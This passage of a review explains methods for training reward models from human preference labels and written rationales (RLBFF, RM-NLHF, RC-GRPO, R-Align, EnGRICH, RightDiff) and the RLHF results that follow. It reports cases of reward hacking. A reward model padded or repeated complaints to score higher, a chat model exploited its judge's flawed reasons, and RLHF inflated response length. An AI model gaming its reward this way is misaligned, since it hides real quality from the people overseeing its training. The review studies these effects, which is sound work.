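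Three volunteers checked 126 of the extracted principles against the feedback. Their majority verdict supported the principle and its answer in 88.9% of cases, though the volunteers agreed only moderately (kappa of 0.447). So about one in nine training examples may misrepresent what the annotator wrote.

The agreement filter also removes much of the specific detail in written feedback. In the JavaScript item, a principle about inserting the extra letters would fail the filter because only two of the three annotators mentioned them, while a general one such as "accuracy" could pass. The final data contains only 1,414 differently worded principles, and 55% of them are single words such as "clarity". The reward model learns that a response is inaccurate, but the training example no longer identifies the mistake.

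### Applying the principles

Wang and colleagues trained one reward model from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to answer only "Yes" or "No". Its reward for a response comes from the probabilities of the two answers:

$$r = \log P(\text{Yes}) - \log P(\text{No})$$

A 50% chance of "Yes" gives a reward of 0, a 90% chance gives about 2.2, and a 99% chance about 4.6. The model can therefore rank two responses that both satisfy a principle. It is about as fast as an ordinary scalar model because it generates only one token, but a developer can change what it rewards by changing the principle. For the oxygen lists, "adherence to prompt requirements" should count against the capitals, while "accuracy of facts" should count against the claim about respiration.

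This model scored 83.6% on RM-Bench and 76.3% on JudgeBench. A Bradley-Terry model with the same base, prompts and responses scored 78.5% and 68.9%. The researchers also trained a generative version from Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, so that it thinks through the principle before answering. It scored 86.2% on RM-Bench and 81.4% on JudgeBench, the best result on JudgeBench's leaderboard at the time. NVIDIA's earlier generative models scored well below this, but the base model had changed again, so the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the principles.

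The two benchmarks mainly test correctness, so the team built a third, PrincipleBench, from the boxes HelpSteer3's annotators ticked to mark faults such as repetition or missing information. It has 487 pairs on which all three annotators agreed. The one-token model scored 91.6% and the Bradley-Terry model 89.5%, a difference of about ten pairs. The generative version scored 83.8%, below every scalar model tested. Wang and colleagues suspect that reasoning models judge mostly on correctness and give too little weight to qualities such as clarity. That would also fit the lack of improvement on chat in HelpSteer3-Preference.

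### Where the improvement comes from

The Bradley-Terry comparison is the best controlled of these experiments, but the two models were not tested in the same way. The researchers chose a principle for the principle-trained model to apply to each category of question, such as "correctness of answer" for maths, while the Bradley-Terry model judged overall quality.

On RM-Bench's safety questions, the choice of principle nearly gave away the answer. The principle was "safety compliance" when the model should prefer a refusal and "compliance with prompt instructions" when it should prefer a helpful reply. For JudgeBench's reasoning questions, the researchers used "ethical compliance", which is an odd principle for logic problems. They may have tried several principles and kept the one that scored best.

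Two further tests in the paper help separate these effects. One used a model trained only to answer whether a response was helpful, based on annotators' ratings instead of principles drawn from what they wrote. The other used the model trained on all the principles but gave it "accuracy of information" as the principle for every question.

| Training data | Principle during the test | RM-Bench | RM-Bench, hard | JudgeBench |
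|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences (Bradley-Terry) | None | 78.5% | 64.2% | 68.9% |
| Helpfulness, yes or no | Helpfulness | 79.9% | 72.2% | 71.4% |
| Principles from feedback | Accuracy for every question | 81.9% | 79.6% | 70.9% |
| Principles from feedback | One for each category | 83.6% | 80.5% | 76.3% |

(*RLBFF* gives the four categories equal weight in the "hard" column, which is why the Bradley-Terry model's score is lower than the 71.9% in HelpSteer3-Preference.)

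On JudgeBench, the principles from the feedback improved results only when the researchers chose one for each category. With a single principle, the model did slightly worse than the model trained on helpfulness. The evidence from RM-Bench is stronger. Even with the same principle for every question, the model trained on feedback beat the helpfulness model by 7.4 points on hard comparisons, where style favours the incorrect response, and by 10.4 points on chat questions. This is the most encouraging sign so far that written reasons can reduce a reward model's bias towards length, perhaps because they separate accuracy from the other qualities annotators like in a response.

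The advantage was much smaller when the researchers repeated the main comparison with an 8-billion-parameter model. Training on principles improved that model's score by only 1.1 points on each benchmark, even with a principle chosen for each category.

It is also unclear whether the principles had to come from written text. After filtering, most are yes-or-no judgments of broad qualities, many of which HelpSteer3's ratings and fault boxes also cover. Training the same model on yes-or-no questions made from those ratings and boxes would show whether the written feedback adds anything. A second test would have a language model judge the same responses on the same principles without reading the feedback. The nearest existing comparison is RewardAnything, whose developers wrote 200 criteria by hand and had several language models apply them. It scored 83.1% on RM-Bench, almost level with NVIDIA's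 one-token model, but only 62.6% on JudgeBench. It has 8 billion parameters, reasons before answering and often changes its verdict when the responses swap places, so its scores don't show whether human feedback makes better training data than machine judgments.

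## Human rationales as a check on a reward model's reasoning

Rewarding a generative reward model only for correct verdicts can reinforce bad reasoning, because with two possible verdicts the model will often be right by luck or for a bad reason. In 2026, several research teams began checking the model's reasoning against human-written reasons, most of them using those written by HelpSteer3's annotators. The model still writes its own critiques, but part of its reward now depends on whether they contain the human reasons.

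### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba developed RM-NLHF (reward modeling from natural language human feedback). They illustrate the problem with a question about the causes of the French Revolution. One response lists an economic crisis, social inequality and the ideas of the Enlightenment. The other mainly blames the weakness of Louis XVI. The reward model correctly ranks the first higher, but its reasoning describes both as factually correct and credits the first for its structure. The human critic objects that the second is historically inaccurate. A model rewarded for this verdict learns to favour structure, and may choose wrongly when the better organised response is the false one.

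The researchers compared models' critiques with the annotators' written rationales in HelpSteer3. When Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right response, its critique missed the annotators' main reasons 26% of the time. The rate was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a small reward model trained on outcomes. On maths problems such mismatches were very rare, because bad reasoning seldom leads to the right answer.

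These percentages depend heavily on the judge. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, ran a similar check on HelpSteer3 with a newer model as the judge and a different text as the reference. They found that only 12% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts had mismatched reasons. In both studies, a critique fails if it departs from the reference, so some failed critiques may give sound reasons that the annotators never mentioned.

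### RM-NLHF: rewarding similarity to a person's critique

The RM-NLHF team needed a reliable way to judge critiques against human text. They labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect, then compared two ways of reproducing those labels. In the first, an LLM judge decides directly whether a critique is correct. In the second, the judge extracts the core arguments from the critique and the annotator's text, leaving out minor complaints, and measures how much they overlap.

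| Judge | Right when judging the critique directly | Right when comparing it with the human text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13 of 49 | 36 of 49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 24 of 49 | 42 of 49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 36 of 49 | 45 of 49 |

The human rationales helped every judge but helped the strongest one least, so better judges may need them less. The sample is also small. If the researchers relied on the annotators' rationales when they labelled the critiques, the comparison favours the second method.

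For training, the team used GPT-5 mini to calculate an F1 score for each critique, which combines the share of the model's core arguments that match the annotator's with the share of the annotator's arguments that the model found. A critique passes if it scores above 0.5. The reward is −1 for a broken format, 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right verdict with a failed critique, and $1+\lambda$ for a right verdict with a passing one, where $\lambda$ is a constant of at most 1. The critique doesn't affect the reward when the verdict is wrong, because the team had found that critiques leading to wrong verdicts were almost always flawed.

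The training algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each pair of responses, the model writes eight critiques, each with a verdict. Training makes critiques with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If all eight verdicts are right, their outcome rewards are equal, and the model learns nothing from the pair with those rewards alone. Rewards for the critiques themselves can still differ, which gives the model something to learn from.

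The model also learned to earn this reward without improving. When the score counted only how many of the annotator's arguments a critique contained, the model wrote long lists of complaints. With the F1 score, it eventually began to repeat the same complaint, so the team had the judge check for repetition first and give such critiques a score of zero.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human text, all of it from HelpSteer3. To cover the rest, the researchers trained a second model, the MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, the responses and the critique. They kept updating it during training because the critiques changed as the reward model learned. In a smaller experiment, they rewarded critiques where human text existed and used outcome rewards elsewhere. This did worse than using outcome rewards everywhere, perhaps because the same kind of critique earned different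 rewards on different pairs.

For a model with 7 billion parameters, rewarding critiques improved accuracy on all seven benchmarks and raised the mean from 61.6% to 63.4%. The paper gives the higher mean as 64.8%, but its seven scores average 63.4%, so the gain is 1.9 points rather than 3.2. The critiques also became more varied, using 4,436 different verbs and adjectives compared with 1,633 after training on outcomes alone. They became more critical too, with words such as "unusable" and "incorrect" appearing more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

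The critiques also helped outside these benchmarks. On HumanEval+, which has 164 programming problems, a small chat model solved 77% on its own. Using the outcome-trained reward model to choose the best of eight attempts lowered this to 75%, while using RM-NLHF raised it to 86%. In a separate test, Wang and colleagues used each reward model to train a chat model. The chat model trained with RM-NLHF won 52% of direct comparisons and lost 39%, averaged over four LLM judges, and its responses were shorter.

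### RC-GRPO: matching reasons one by one

A single similarity score can hide which reasons a model missed. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), a separate team at Alibaba, therefore compared reasons individually in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They had GPT-5 split each human rationale in a sample from HelpSteer3 into separate reasons and drop the vague ones. Another language model then matched these one to one with the reasons given by the model under test, so one broad statement could not count as several matches. The researchers define a model's "rationale consistency" as the share of these human reasons that the model also gave.

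In their main example, a user wants powerful ads for something called Tips, based on the idea of playing a game in advance to relieve stress, with a "count limit" of 100. The annotators preferred Response B and gave four reasons:

- Response A never names the product, "Tips".
- Response A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads.
- Response A goes over 100 characters.
- Response B leaves out the idea of playing in advance.

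OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both chose Response B. o3 gave three of the four reasons. o3-mini gave none of them, and instead praised Response B for its emoji and for labelling its ads "Under 100 Characters", without checking that they were.

The example also shows a weakness of the method. The user did not say whether the limit was in characters or words, and Response A contains only about 65 words. If the user meant words, the third reason is wrong, but a model would still lose credit for leaving it out.

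The best of 19 models gave only about 40% of the human reasons, and the researchers conclude that language models can't yet replace people in this role. But the 40% is hard to interpret because they do not report how often a second person would give the same reasons. That share may also be low. In HelpSteer3's JavaScript item, for example, one of the three annotators never mentioned the missing letters.

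The researchers call right verdicts with wrong reasons "deceptive alignment". In AI safety research, the term usually refers to a model hiding its real aims during training. These tests suggest only that o3-mini judged carelessly, not that it was hiding anything.

For training, the team multiplied the outcome reward by a score called average precision, which is higher when matching reasons come early in the list. Suppose an annotator gave four reasons, and the model's first and third reasons each match one of them. All of the model's reasons are matches at the first position, and two-thirds are at the third, so the score is

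$$\frac{1 + \tfrac{2}{3}}{4} \approx 0.42$$

If the matches came first and second, the score would be 0.50. A wrong verdict earns nothing, whatever the reasons. When the researchers rewarded only the reasons, the model began to give verdicts that contradicted its own critiques.

*EnGRICH* later named this method RC-GRPO. Wang and colleagues compared it with outcome rewards on the HelpSteer3 data. The method raised the accuracy of Qwen3-14B, an open Alibaba model, from 83.6% to 86.7% on RM-Bench and from 70.0% to 79.1% on JudgeBench. A larger Qwen model gained 2.2 and 6.3 points on the same tests. Most of these gains are large enough to take seriously, though JudgeBench is a small test.

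Training on outcomes alone also raised the share of the model's reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other, from about 18% before training to 62%. The model seemed to be justifying a choice it had already made. With RC-GRPO, such praise almost disappeared. The improvement from RC-GRPO carried over only weakly to creative writing judged by different annotators, where rationale consistency rose from 23.9% to 25.3%, while outcome-only training lowered it to 16.8%.

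The team then trained a chat model with each kind of reward model. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, a benchmark with an LLM judge, RC-GRPO's chat model scored 69.1%, compared with 62.0% for the outcome version. It also scored higher on hard general prompts, 21.2% to 19.1%, but the margins of error overlap. Wang and colleagues suggest that creative prompts often contain detailed requirements, such as a word limit, that a careless judge overlooks.

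### R-Align: no credit without a good reason

R-Align uses a stricter reward, which is 1 if the model's verdict is right and a judge accepts its reasons, and 0 otherwise. The judge checks the critique for the factors that decided the reference verdict, so a critique that praises bullet points fails if the reference verdict was based on empathy.

Gemini 3 Pro wrote all the references. For HelpSteer3, it merged several annotators' reviews into one text. For the other datasets, which have only labels, the researchers told it which response was preferred and asked it to explain why. R-Align therefore combines human reasons with a language model's guesses at them, and its results don't distinguish between the two.

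On HelpSteer3, 40.0% of the correct verdicts from an untrained Qwen3-14B had mismatched reasons. Outcome training raised this share to 46.9%, even though accuracy improved slightly, from 74.1% to 75.5%. R-Align lowered the share to 29.2% and raised accuracy to 76.3%.

Lai and colleagues also provide the best evidence that poor reasons matter when a reward model is used to train a chat model. They compared Qwen3-14B with RRM-32B, a larger reward model with almost the same accuracy on HelpSteer3 (74.7%) but many more mismatched reasons (59.0%). The chat model trained with Qwen3-14B as its judge kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B earned steadily higher rewards while its benchmark scores collapsed. This suggests that the second chat model learned to exploit its judge's bad reasons.

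Across the reward models tested, accuracy on HelpSteer3 had a correlation of only 0.37 with the quality of the resulting chat model. Counting a verdict as correct only if its reasons also passed raised the correlation to 0.95. This result is based on only about seven reward models, and RRM-32B's collapse may account for much of it. The correlation was about as high (0.92 and 0.96) on two datasets for which Gemini had written the reasons without any human text, so checking reasons was useful here even without human-written ones.

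The chat model averaged 61.7% over eight benchmarks with R-Align as the judge, compared with 59.4% with the outcome version and 59.1% with the untrained judge.

### EnGRICH: turning human text into key points

EnGRICH, from researchers at Tsinghua University and Tencent, makes the fullest use of human rationales so far. The other methods reduce an annotator's text to a single number. *EnGRICH* keeps it as a short list of key points, which it uses both to score critiques and to help the model revise its failures. Before the main training, the researchers prepare two helper models:

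1. A much stronger model, Qwen3.7-Max, turns each human rationale into key points. Each is a specific claim about one response that a reader can check.
2. The team trains a rubric generator to write such lists. It sees only the prompt and the two responses, so it can also write lists for pairs without human text.
3. A verifier learns to compare a critique with the list and label each key point. The label is "match" if the critique covers the point correctly, "missing" if it leaves out all or part of it, and "incorrect" if it contradicts it.

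Here is how the labels might look for a critique of the two oxygen lists in the HelpSteer2-Preference guidelines. Both the key points and the critique are hypothetical.

| Key point | What the critique contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Response 1 uses lower-case letters from d | The same point | Match |
| Response 2 uses capitals | The same point | Match |
| Response 2 recommends respiration, which consumes oxygen | The same point | Match |
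| Response 2 recommends exercise, which also consumes oxygen | Nothing about exercise | Missing |
| Response 1 is right that algae release oxygen | A claim that algae don't release oxygen | Incorrect |

If $m$ key points match, $u$ are missing and $e$ are incorrect, the critique's score is

$$q = \frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

Here $m=3$, $u=1$ and $e=1$, so the score is 6/9, or 0.67. Adding the point about exercise would raise it to 0.80. Correcting the claim about algae would raise it to 0.89, and deleting that claim would raise it to 0.75. A false statement therefore lowers the score more than an omission does, but only if it concerns something on the list. For example, adding a false claim that Response 2 contains a spelling mistake would not change the critique's score.

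The reward for a right verdict is $1 + 0.5q$, or 1.33 in the example. A wrong verdict gets 0 and an unreadable answer gets −1. A right verdict with a useless critique still gets 1, more than any wrong verdict, so $q$ only affects how right verdicts rank against each other.

As in RM-NLHF, the model writes eight critiques for each pair. If all eight reach the wrong verdict, they get equal rewards, which give GRPO no training signal. EnGRICH then picks one critique at random and has the model revise it using the key points and their labels, without revealing the right answer. If the revision reaches the right verdict, it replaces the original critique. Training then teaches the model to write such a critique without the key points or labels.

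The rubric generator also continues to learn. It writes several lists for each pair, and each list is used to score the same eight critiques. A list gets a higher reward if critiques with the right verdict score higher than those with the wrong one. Where human text exists, the list's ranking of the critiques must also match the ranking based on the human key points. After training, the reward model runs without either helper model.

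### EnGRICH against the other methods

The researchers trained two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Google's Gemma3-12B, on 60,000 preference pairs. The 12,000 pairs from HelpSteer3 had human-written rationales, while the 48,000 from other datasets had only labels. The researchers tested every method on the same seven benchmarks, and the table shows the mean scores.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-12B |
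|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 63.1% |
| Imitating the human text | 61.4% | 65.2% |
| DPO on its own right and wrong judgments | 65.8% | 66.9% |
| Outcome rewards | 65.9% | 67.4% |
| RC-GRPO | 65.9% | 66.6% |
| RM-NLHF | 66.3% | 67.2% |
| EnGRICH | 69.2% | 70.3% |

Imitation made Qwen worse, as might be expected from NVIDIA's 2024 experiment, but it helped Gemma. EnGRICH scored about 3 points higher than outcome rewards with both models and did better on all seven benchmarks. With Qwen, the largest gains were 6.4 points on HREF, which tests agreement with human judgments of how well responses follow instructions, and 5.1 points on a test of writing quality. The gain on RM-Bench was only 1.3 points. EnGRICH therefore seems to help most where no single answer is correct, which is also where written reasons should be most useful.

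RM-NLHF and RC-GRPO did much worse here than in their developers' own tests. RM-NLHF was 0.3 points above outcome rewards for Qwen and 0.2 below for Gemma, compared with a gain of 1.9 points in its own paper. RM-NLHF's developers used a model that reasons at length before answering, nearly three times as many pairs, and three times as much human text. Its benefit may depend on these differences, or the EnGRICH team may have tuned their own method more carefully than the others.

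RC-GRPO was at a clearer disadvantage because it needs human text for every pair, so it trained on only 12,000 of the 60,000 pairs. For Qwen, it nearly matched outcome rewards with a fifth of the data, which could count in its favour. A fair test would also train on outcomes alone using the same 12,000 pairs, but *EnGRICH* does not include that comparison.

### Where EnGRICH's improvement comes from

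The researchers removed one part of EnGRICH at a time and retrained Gemma. The last column shows how often a correct verdict came with a critique that GPT-5.5 judged to share too few of the annotators' core arguments.

| Version | Mean of seven benchmarks | Right verdicts with unreliable critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Full EnGRICH | 70.3% | 17.1% |
| No revision of failed critiques | 69.3% | 19.9% |
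| No reward for the critique's score | 68.2% | 25.8% |
| Critique checks only on pairs with human text | 67.4% | 22.1% |
| Rubric generator stops learning after its first stage | 66.7% | 23.0% |

The last two rows show that human text did not help by itself. Using the key points only on the 12,000 pairs with human text gave 67.4%, the same as outcome rewards. When the rubric generator learned from human text but then stopped learning, the result was slightly worse than with outcome rewards. Human text helped only when the rubric generator kept learning during the main training, mostly from pairs that had only preference labels.

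A rubric generator could in principle learn from labels alone. To test whether human rationales help, the researchers used 0, 3,000, 6,000 and 12,000 of them while keeping the same 60,000 labeled pairs. Benchmark accuracy, critique quality and the accuracy of the key points all improved with more rationales, and much of the benefit appeared with a few thousand. This is stronger evidence for the value of rationales than a comparison with outcome rewards alone, because every version used the same labels.

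Even so, each extra example in the experiment includes key points from Qwen3.7-Max, a far stronger model than the two being trained, as well as human text. Qwen3.7-Max may fill gaps in what the annotator wrote, or phrase the points so they are easier to learn from. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the stronger model's knowledge rather than the annotator's.

Using GPT-5.5 to judge the critiques adds further uncertainty. By the measure in the table, about 83% of the full model's correct verdicts had reliable critiques. A stricter measure, which matches individual reasons on pairs that every method judged correctly, showed only 19% overlap with the human reasons, and 15% without the reward for the critique's score. EnGRICH improves on both measures, but the first suggests that the model reasons much more like an annotator than the second does.

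### Revising answers and training chat models

Better critiques should also help a model correct its answers. The EnGRICH team had two larger models write eight answers to each of 1,164 maths, programming and general questions. Each reward model picked two of the eight and wrote a critique, and the larger model then edited the answers into one. EnGRICH improved on direct answering by more than outcome rewards, RC-GRPO or RM-NLHF did. But the reward models also chose which answers to edit, so better choices could explain part of the difference. Giving every reward model the same two answers would test the critiques alone.

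The researchers also used the Gemma reward models to train Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small chat model, for 100 steps on HelpSteer3 prompts.

| Reward model | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard v2, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 84.8% | 39.6% | 15.2% |
| Outcome rewards | 83.7% | 40.5% | 19.2% |
| RC-GRPO | 83.6% | 40.2% | 18.9% |
| RM-NLHF | 84.1% | 40.4% | 19.7% |
| EnGRICH | 87.1% | 42.8% | 21.4% |

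IFEval is the most useful of these tests because a program checks whether each response follows exact instructions, such as a minimum number of words. The other two rely on LLM judges, which may give high scores to the same features as the reward model does. EnGRICH raised the chat model's IFEval score, while the other methods lowered it slightly. The differences are only a few points on one small chat model, but they agree with the reward models' benchmark results.

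### RightDiff: reasons without human text

A strong language model can also write the answer key from the responses alone, as Qwen3.5-397B does in *RIGHTDIFF* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026). For each pair, the model lists the differences between the responses and marks each as material or immaterial. A factual mistake is material, while length and decorative formatting usually aren't. The model then turns the material differences into criteria without seeing the full responses again, so that it can't simply invent criteria to justify choosing a particular response. Finally, it judges both responses by these criteria and picks the better one.

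The researchers kept only the examples in which the model chose the same response as the existing label and quoted the responses accurately. People therefore provided many of the labels but none of the reasons. The team fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 50,000 of these examples, then used reinforcement learning on 5,000 difficult pairs. The reward is zero for a wrong verdict and otherwise depends on how much of the reference evidence the model finds. Only a limited number of claims can earn credit because, without a limit, the model listed about eight differences per pair instead of three.

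Outcome rewards raised the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the original RewardBench from 84.2% to 85.4%, but lowered it on RM-Bench from 73.5% to 71.8%. RightDiff reached 86.1% and 76.1%. It beat outcome rewards on RM-Bench by 4.3 points, a larger lead than the RC-GRPO and EnGRICH teams report for their own methods on that benchmark. RightDiff's results show that rewarding reasons can help even if no person wrote them. Its larger lead doesn't make it the better method, since the starting points differ.

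On RM-Bench, using the same small model, Qwen3-4B, RightDiff scored 74.1% and EnGRICH scored 75.1%. Their training data and methods differ too much to draw any conclusion about human text from the one-point gap.

On HelpSteer3, outcome rewards had a similar effect on the models' reasons in three of these studies.

| Method | What the study counts | Before reinforcement learning | With outcome rewards | With rewards for reasons |
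|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-GRPO | Human reasons that the model gives (higher is better) | 25.1% | 21.1% | 37.2% |
| R-Align (14B) | Right verdicts with mismatched reasons (lower is better) | 40.0% | 46.9% | 29.2% |
| RightDiff | Right verdicts with mismatched reasons (lower is better) | 10.8% | 22.5% | 4.6% |

The improvements in the last column are partly expected, because each method trains the model on something close to what the study then measures. The decline in the quality of the model's reasons under outcome rewards is more informative, because that training did not aim to make them worse. Three teams found this decline using different judges and different references.

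Chen and colleagues selected pairs on which HelpSteer3's annotators agreed, then had Qwen3.7-Max produce the reference evidence, so RightDiff's figures in this table do not measure agreement with what the annotators wrote. The reward model and Qwen3.7-Max both belong to Alibaba's Qwen family, so they may share tendencies in judging responses that people do not have.

To test directly what the annotators contribute, researchers could have the same strong model write two sets of key points for the same pairs, one from the annotators' texts and one from the responses alone. They could then train EnGRICH on each set and have people, rather than another language model, judge the resulting critiques.

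## Whether chat responses improve

Accuracy on a reward-model benchmark is only indirect evidence that a reward model will lead to better chat responses. NVIDIA also tested the responses themselves. It used the preference labels for RLHF and used the written feedback to train two models, one that comments on responses and one that edits them. Language models judged nearly all of these tests, so the results depend on how accurate their judgments are.

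### Four benchmarks with model judges

Wang and colleagues used four benchmarks across these experiments.

| Benchmark | Prompts | What the judge does |
|---|---|---|
| MT Bench | 80 questions in eight categories, each with a follow-up | Scores each response from 1 to 10 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 mostly simple requests | Compares the response with one from GPT-4 Turbo |
| Arena Hard | 500 difficult requests, more than half about coding | Compares the response with one from the March 2023 version of GPT-4 |
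| WildBench | 1,024 varied requests from real users | Scores each response |

NVIDIA's papers rely most on Arena Hard. Li, Chiang and colleagues built it from 200,000 prompts submitted to Chatbot Arena (*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, 2024). On that site, people vote between two anonymous models. The researchers had GPT-4 Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and complexity, and kept only prompts with at least six. In the test, a judge model writes its own answer to each prompt, then compares the tested model's response with the older GPT-4's on a five-step scale. It repeats the comparison with the order reversed. The score is the tested model's estimated win rate against the older GPT-4. Testing a model costs about $20. Arena Hard's ranking of 20 models had a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking from Chatbot Arena's voters.

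A benchmark can rank ordinary models well and still overrate a model that training has pushed towards something the judge favours. Length is the best-known example. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its ordinary responses was 22.9% when it was told to be concise and 64.3% when it was asked for as much detail as possible.

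They corrected for this by fitting a formula to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{model } m \text{ preferred}) = \sigma\left(\theta_m + \phi_m \tanh\left(\frac{\Delta}{s}\right) + \psi_m \gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's quality compared with the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two responses, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so each extra word counts for less than the one before. The last term accounts for the difficulty of prompt $x$. The researchers get the corrected score by setting $\Delta$ to zero and recalculating. If two models are equally good, $\phi_m$ is 1, and one model's responses are longer by $s$, the formula gives that model a 68% win rate before the correction and 50% after it.

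With this correction, GPT-4 Turbo's score ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6% under the same two instructions. Open models trained with RLHF lost the most places in the ranking, which suggests that their training rewarded length. The AlpacaEval 2 scores in NVIDIA's papers include the correction, but requested length can still affect them. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that changing the requested length moved another model's corrected score from 23% to 29%.

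Arena Hard has the same weakness. Li and colleagues raised the score of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 44.5 to 53.5 just by asking the model for more detail. Their correction for length and formatting removes this advantage, but NVIDIA's papers don't mention using it. A gain of several points on Arena Hard could therefore come from more detail alone.

### RLHF with the labels alone

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with three algorithms, DPO, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and REINFORCE. DPO learns directly from the annotated pairs. In the other two, the chat model writes new responses and the project's best reward model scores them. PPO compares each score with the score predicted by another model, called a critic. REINFORCE, which dates from 1992, doesn't need a critic.

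In NVIDIA's version of REINFORCE, the chat model writes four responses to each prompt. Training then compares the reward of each response with the average of the other three, which is known as a leave-one-out baseline:

$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j$$

$R_i$ is the reward for response $i$, minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Training makes the response more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose the four rewards are −4, −6, −6 and −8. For the first response, the other three rewards average −6.67, so its $A$ is 2.67. The two middle responses get 0 and the last gets −2.67. Subtracting this baseline is useful because Bradley-Terry rewards have no natural zero. Without it, four negative rewards would penalize all four responses, including the best one.

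| Model | MT Bench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena Hard | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | 8.22 | 38.1 | 55.7 | 1,729 |
| After DPO (best version) | 8.74 | 41.0 | 52.9 | 1,515 |
| After PPO | 8.74 | 43.8 | 58.6 | 1,843 |
| After REINFORCE | 8.98 | 57.6 | 85.0 | 2,200 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 8.74 | 57.5 | 79.3 | 1,752 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 8.81 | 52.4 | 79.2 | 1,620 |

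DPO and PPO left the Arena Hard score within the margin of error of its starting value, while REINFORCE raised it by 29 points. PPO and REINFORCE used the same reward model and prompts, so the annotations can't explain the 26-point gap between them. Wang and colleagues attribute the gap to errors in PPO's critic. REINFORCE also sampled four times as many responses at each step. A developer who tried only PPO might have concluded that the labels were of little use.

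Comparing models trained with DPO gives better evidence about the data. When the researchers replaced the annotators' direct preferences with preferences derived from their helpfulness ratings, the Arena Hard score fell from 52.8 to 47.7 and the AlpacaEval 2 score from 40.4 to 32.6. Direct preferences were more useful than derived ones for training a chat model, as they had been for training reward models.

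RLHF hardly changed the model's general knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 82.2 to 82.4, while its score on school maths problems fell from 91.6 to 90.9 and its score on a programming test rose by 3 points. The researchers cite these results to show that training did no damage. Because knowledge changed so little, most of the 29-point gain probably came from how the model presents and develops its answers. Changes of this kind can be a real improvement. When asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the REINFORCE model spelled the word out and correctly counted three, while the original model, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all answered two.

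Responses after REINFORCE were 27% longer, but the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 score also rose by almost 20 points, so length is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. The lead over GPT-4o and Claude is less convincing. Wang and colleagues warn that the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, was generally considered weaker than both models and may not have been able to assess such responses properly.

### Higher scores and much longer responses

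Wang and colleagues used REINFORCE again for HelpSteer3-Preference, starting from the newer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They compared reward models trained on the English subsets, on the Multilingual subset and on the older HelpSteer2-Preference data.

| Reward model | Its RM-Bench accuracy | MT Bench | Arena Hard | WildBench | Length on Arena Hard (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before RLHF) | – | 8.29 | 62.4 | 52.5 | 3,020 |
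| English | 79.9% | 9.24 | 87.0 | 60.0 | 10,203 |
| Multilingual | 82.4% | 8.81 | 69.8 | 55.5 | 2,946 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 70.7% | 9.04 | 80.7 | 58.9 | 3,558 |

Of the three reward models, the one with the highest accuracy on RM-Bench produced the weakest chat model, and the one with the lowest accuracy produced the second-best. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but these results show that a developer can safely infer little from RM-Bench scores about the chat model's responses.

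Length probably explains part of the reversal, because judges of chat responses often have the same preference for length and formatting that RM-Bench penalises in reward models. RLHF with the English reward model made responses more than three times as long and raised the average number of headings from 0.6 to 9, greatly amplifying the mild preference for length in the English training data.

NVIDIA's example is a request for a folk melody in ABC notation, which uses letters to write music. The original model gave a melody and a few paragraphs of explanation. After training with the English reward model, it added a guide to the notation, a line-by-line commentary, a list of software and five tips for composers. The extra text contains mistakes, such as describing "A4" as a whole note when it is a half note at the note length just set. The model trained with the multilingual reward model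 gave a melody and one paragraph of explanation.

Wang and colleagues think the longer response would help beginners, who can skip what they don't need, but accept that real users may not want all of it. They suggest that many of the General annotators may have been beginners on the topics they judged. Beginners are also less likely to notice the mistake about A4.

It is hard to say how much of the English model's 24.6-point gain is due to length. Asking for more detail raised a closely related model's Arena Hard score by 9 points, but the effect may be larger when responses triple in length. For this paper, the researchers replaced AlpacaEval 2 with WildBench because many recent models could answer AlpacaEval's simple prompts well. As a result, none of the three chat models has a length-corrected score.

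The other two results are easier to interpret because response length changed less. The multilingual reward model raised the Arena Hard score by 7.4 points and made responses slightly shorter. The HelpSteer2-Preference reward model raised the score by 18.3 points and made responses 18% longer. Human labels therefore seem to improve responses even without a large increase in length. The evidence that the newer English data is better than the older data is weaker. The newer data's 6-point lead on Arena Hard came with responses almost three times as long, and its lead on WildBench was only 1.1 points.

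The training runs also differed in length and prompts. The English run lasted 430 steps, compared with 90 for the multilingual one and 100 for the older data. Each run used the prompts from its own dataset, so the multilingual chat model was trained on requests in languages such as Chinese and Korean but tested mostly in English. The first attempt with the English reward model collapsed after about 140 steps, and the team had to lower the learning rate.

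### One model comments and another edits

The written feedback in HelpSteer3 has a different use. Wang and colleagues trained models to do what its annotators and editors did, so that a chat response goes through a round of revision before the user sees it:

1. A chat model writes a first response.
2. A feedback model writes ten separate critiques of it.
3. Software discards any critique that calls the response perfectly helpful, and picks up to three of the others at random.
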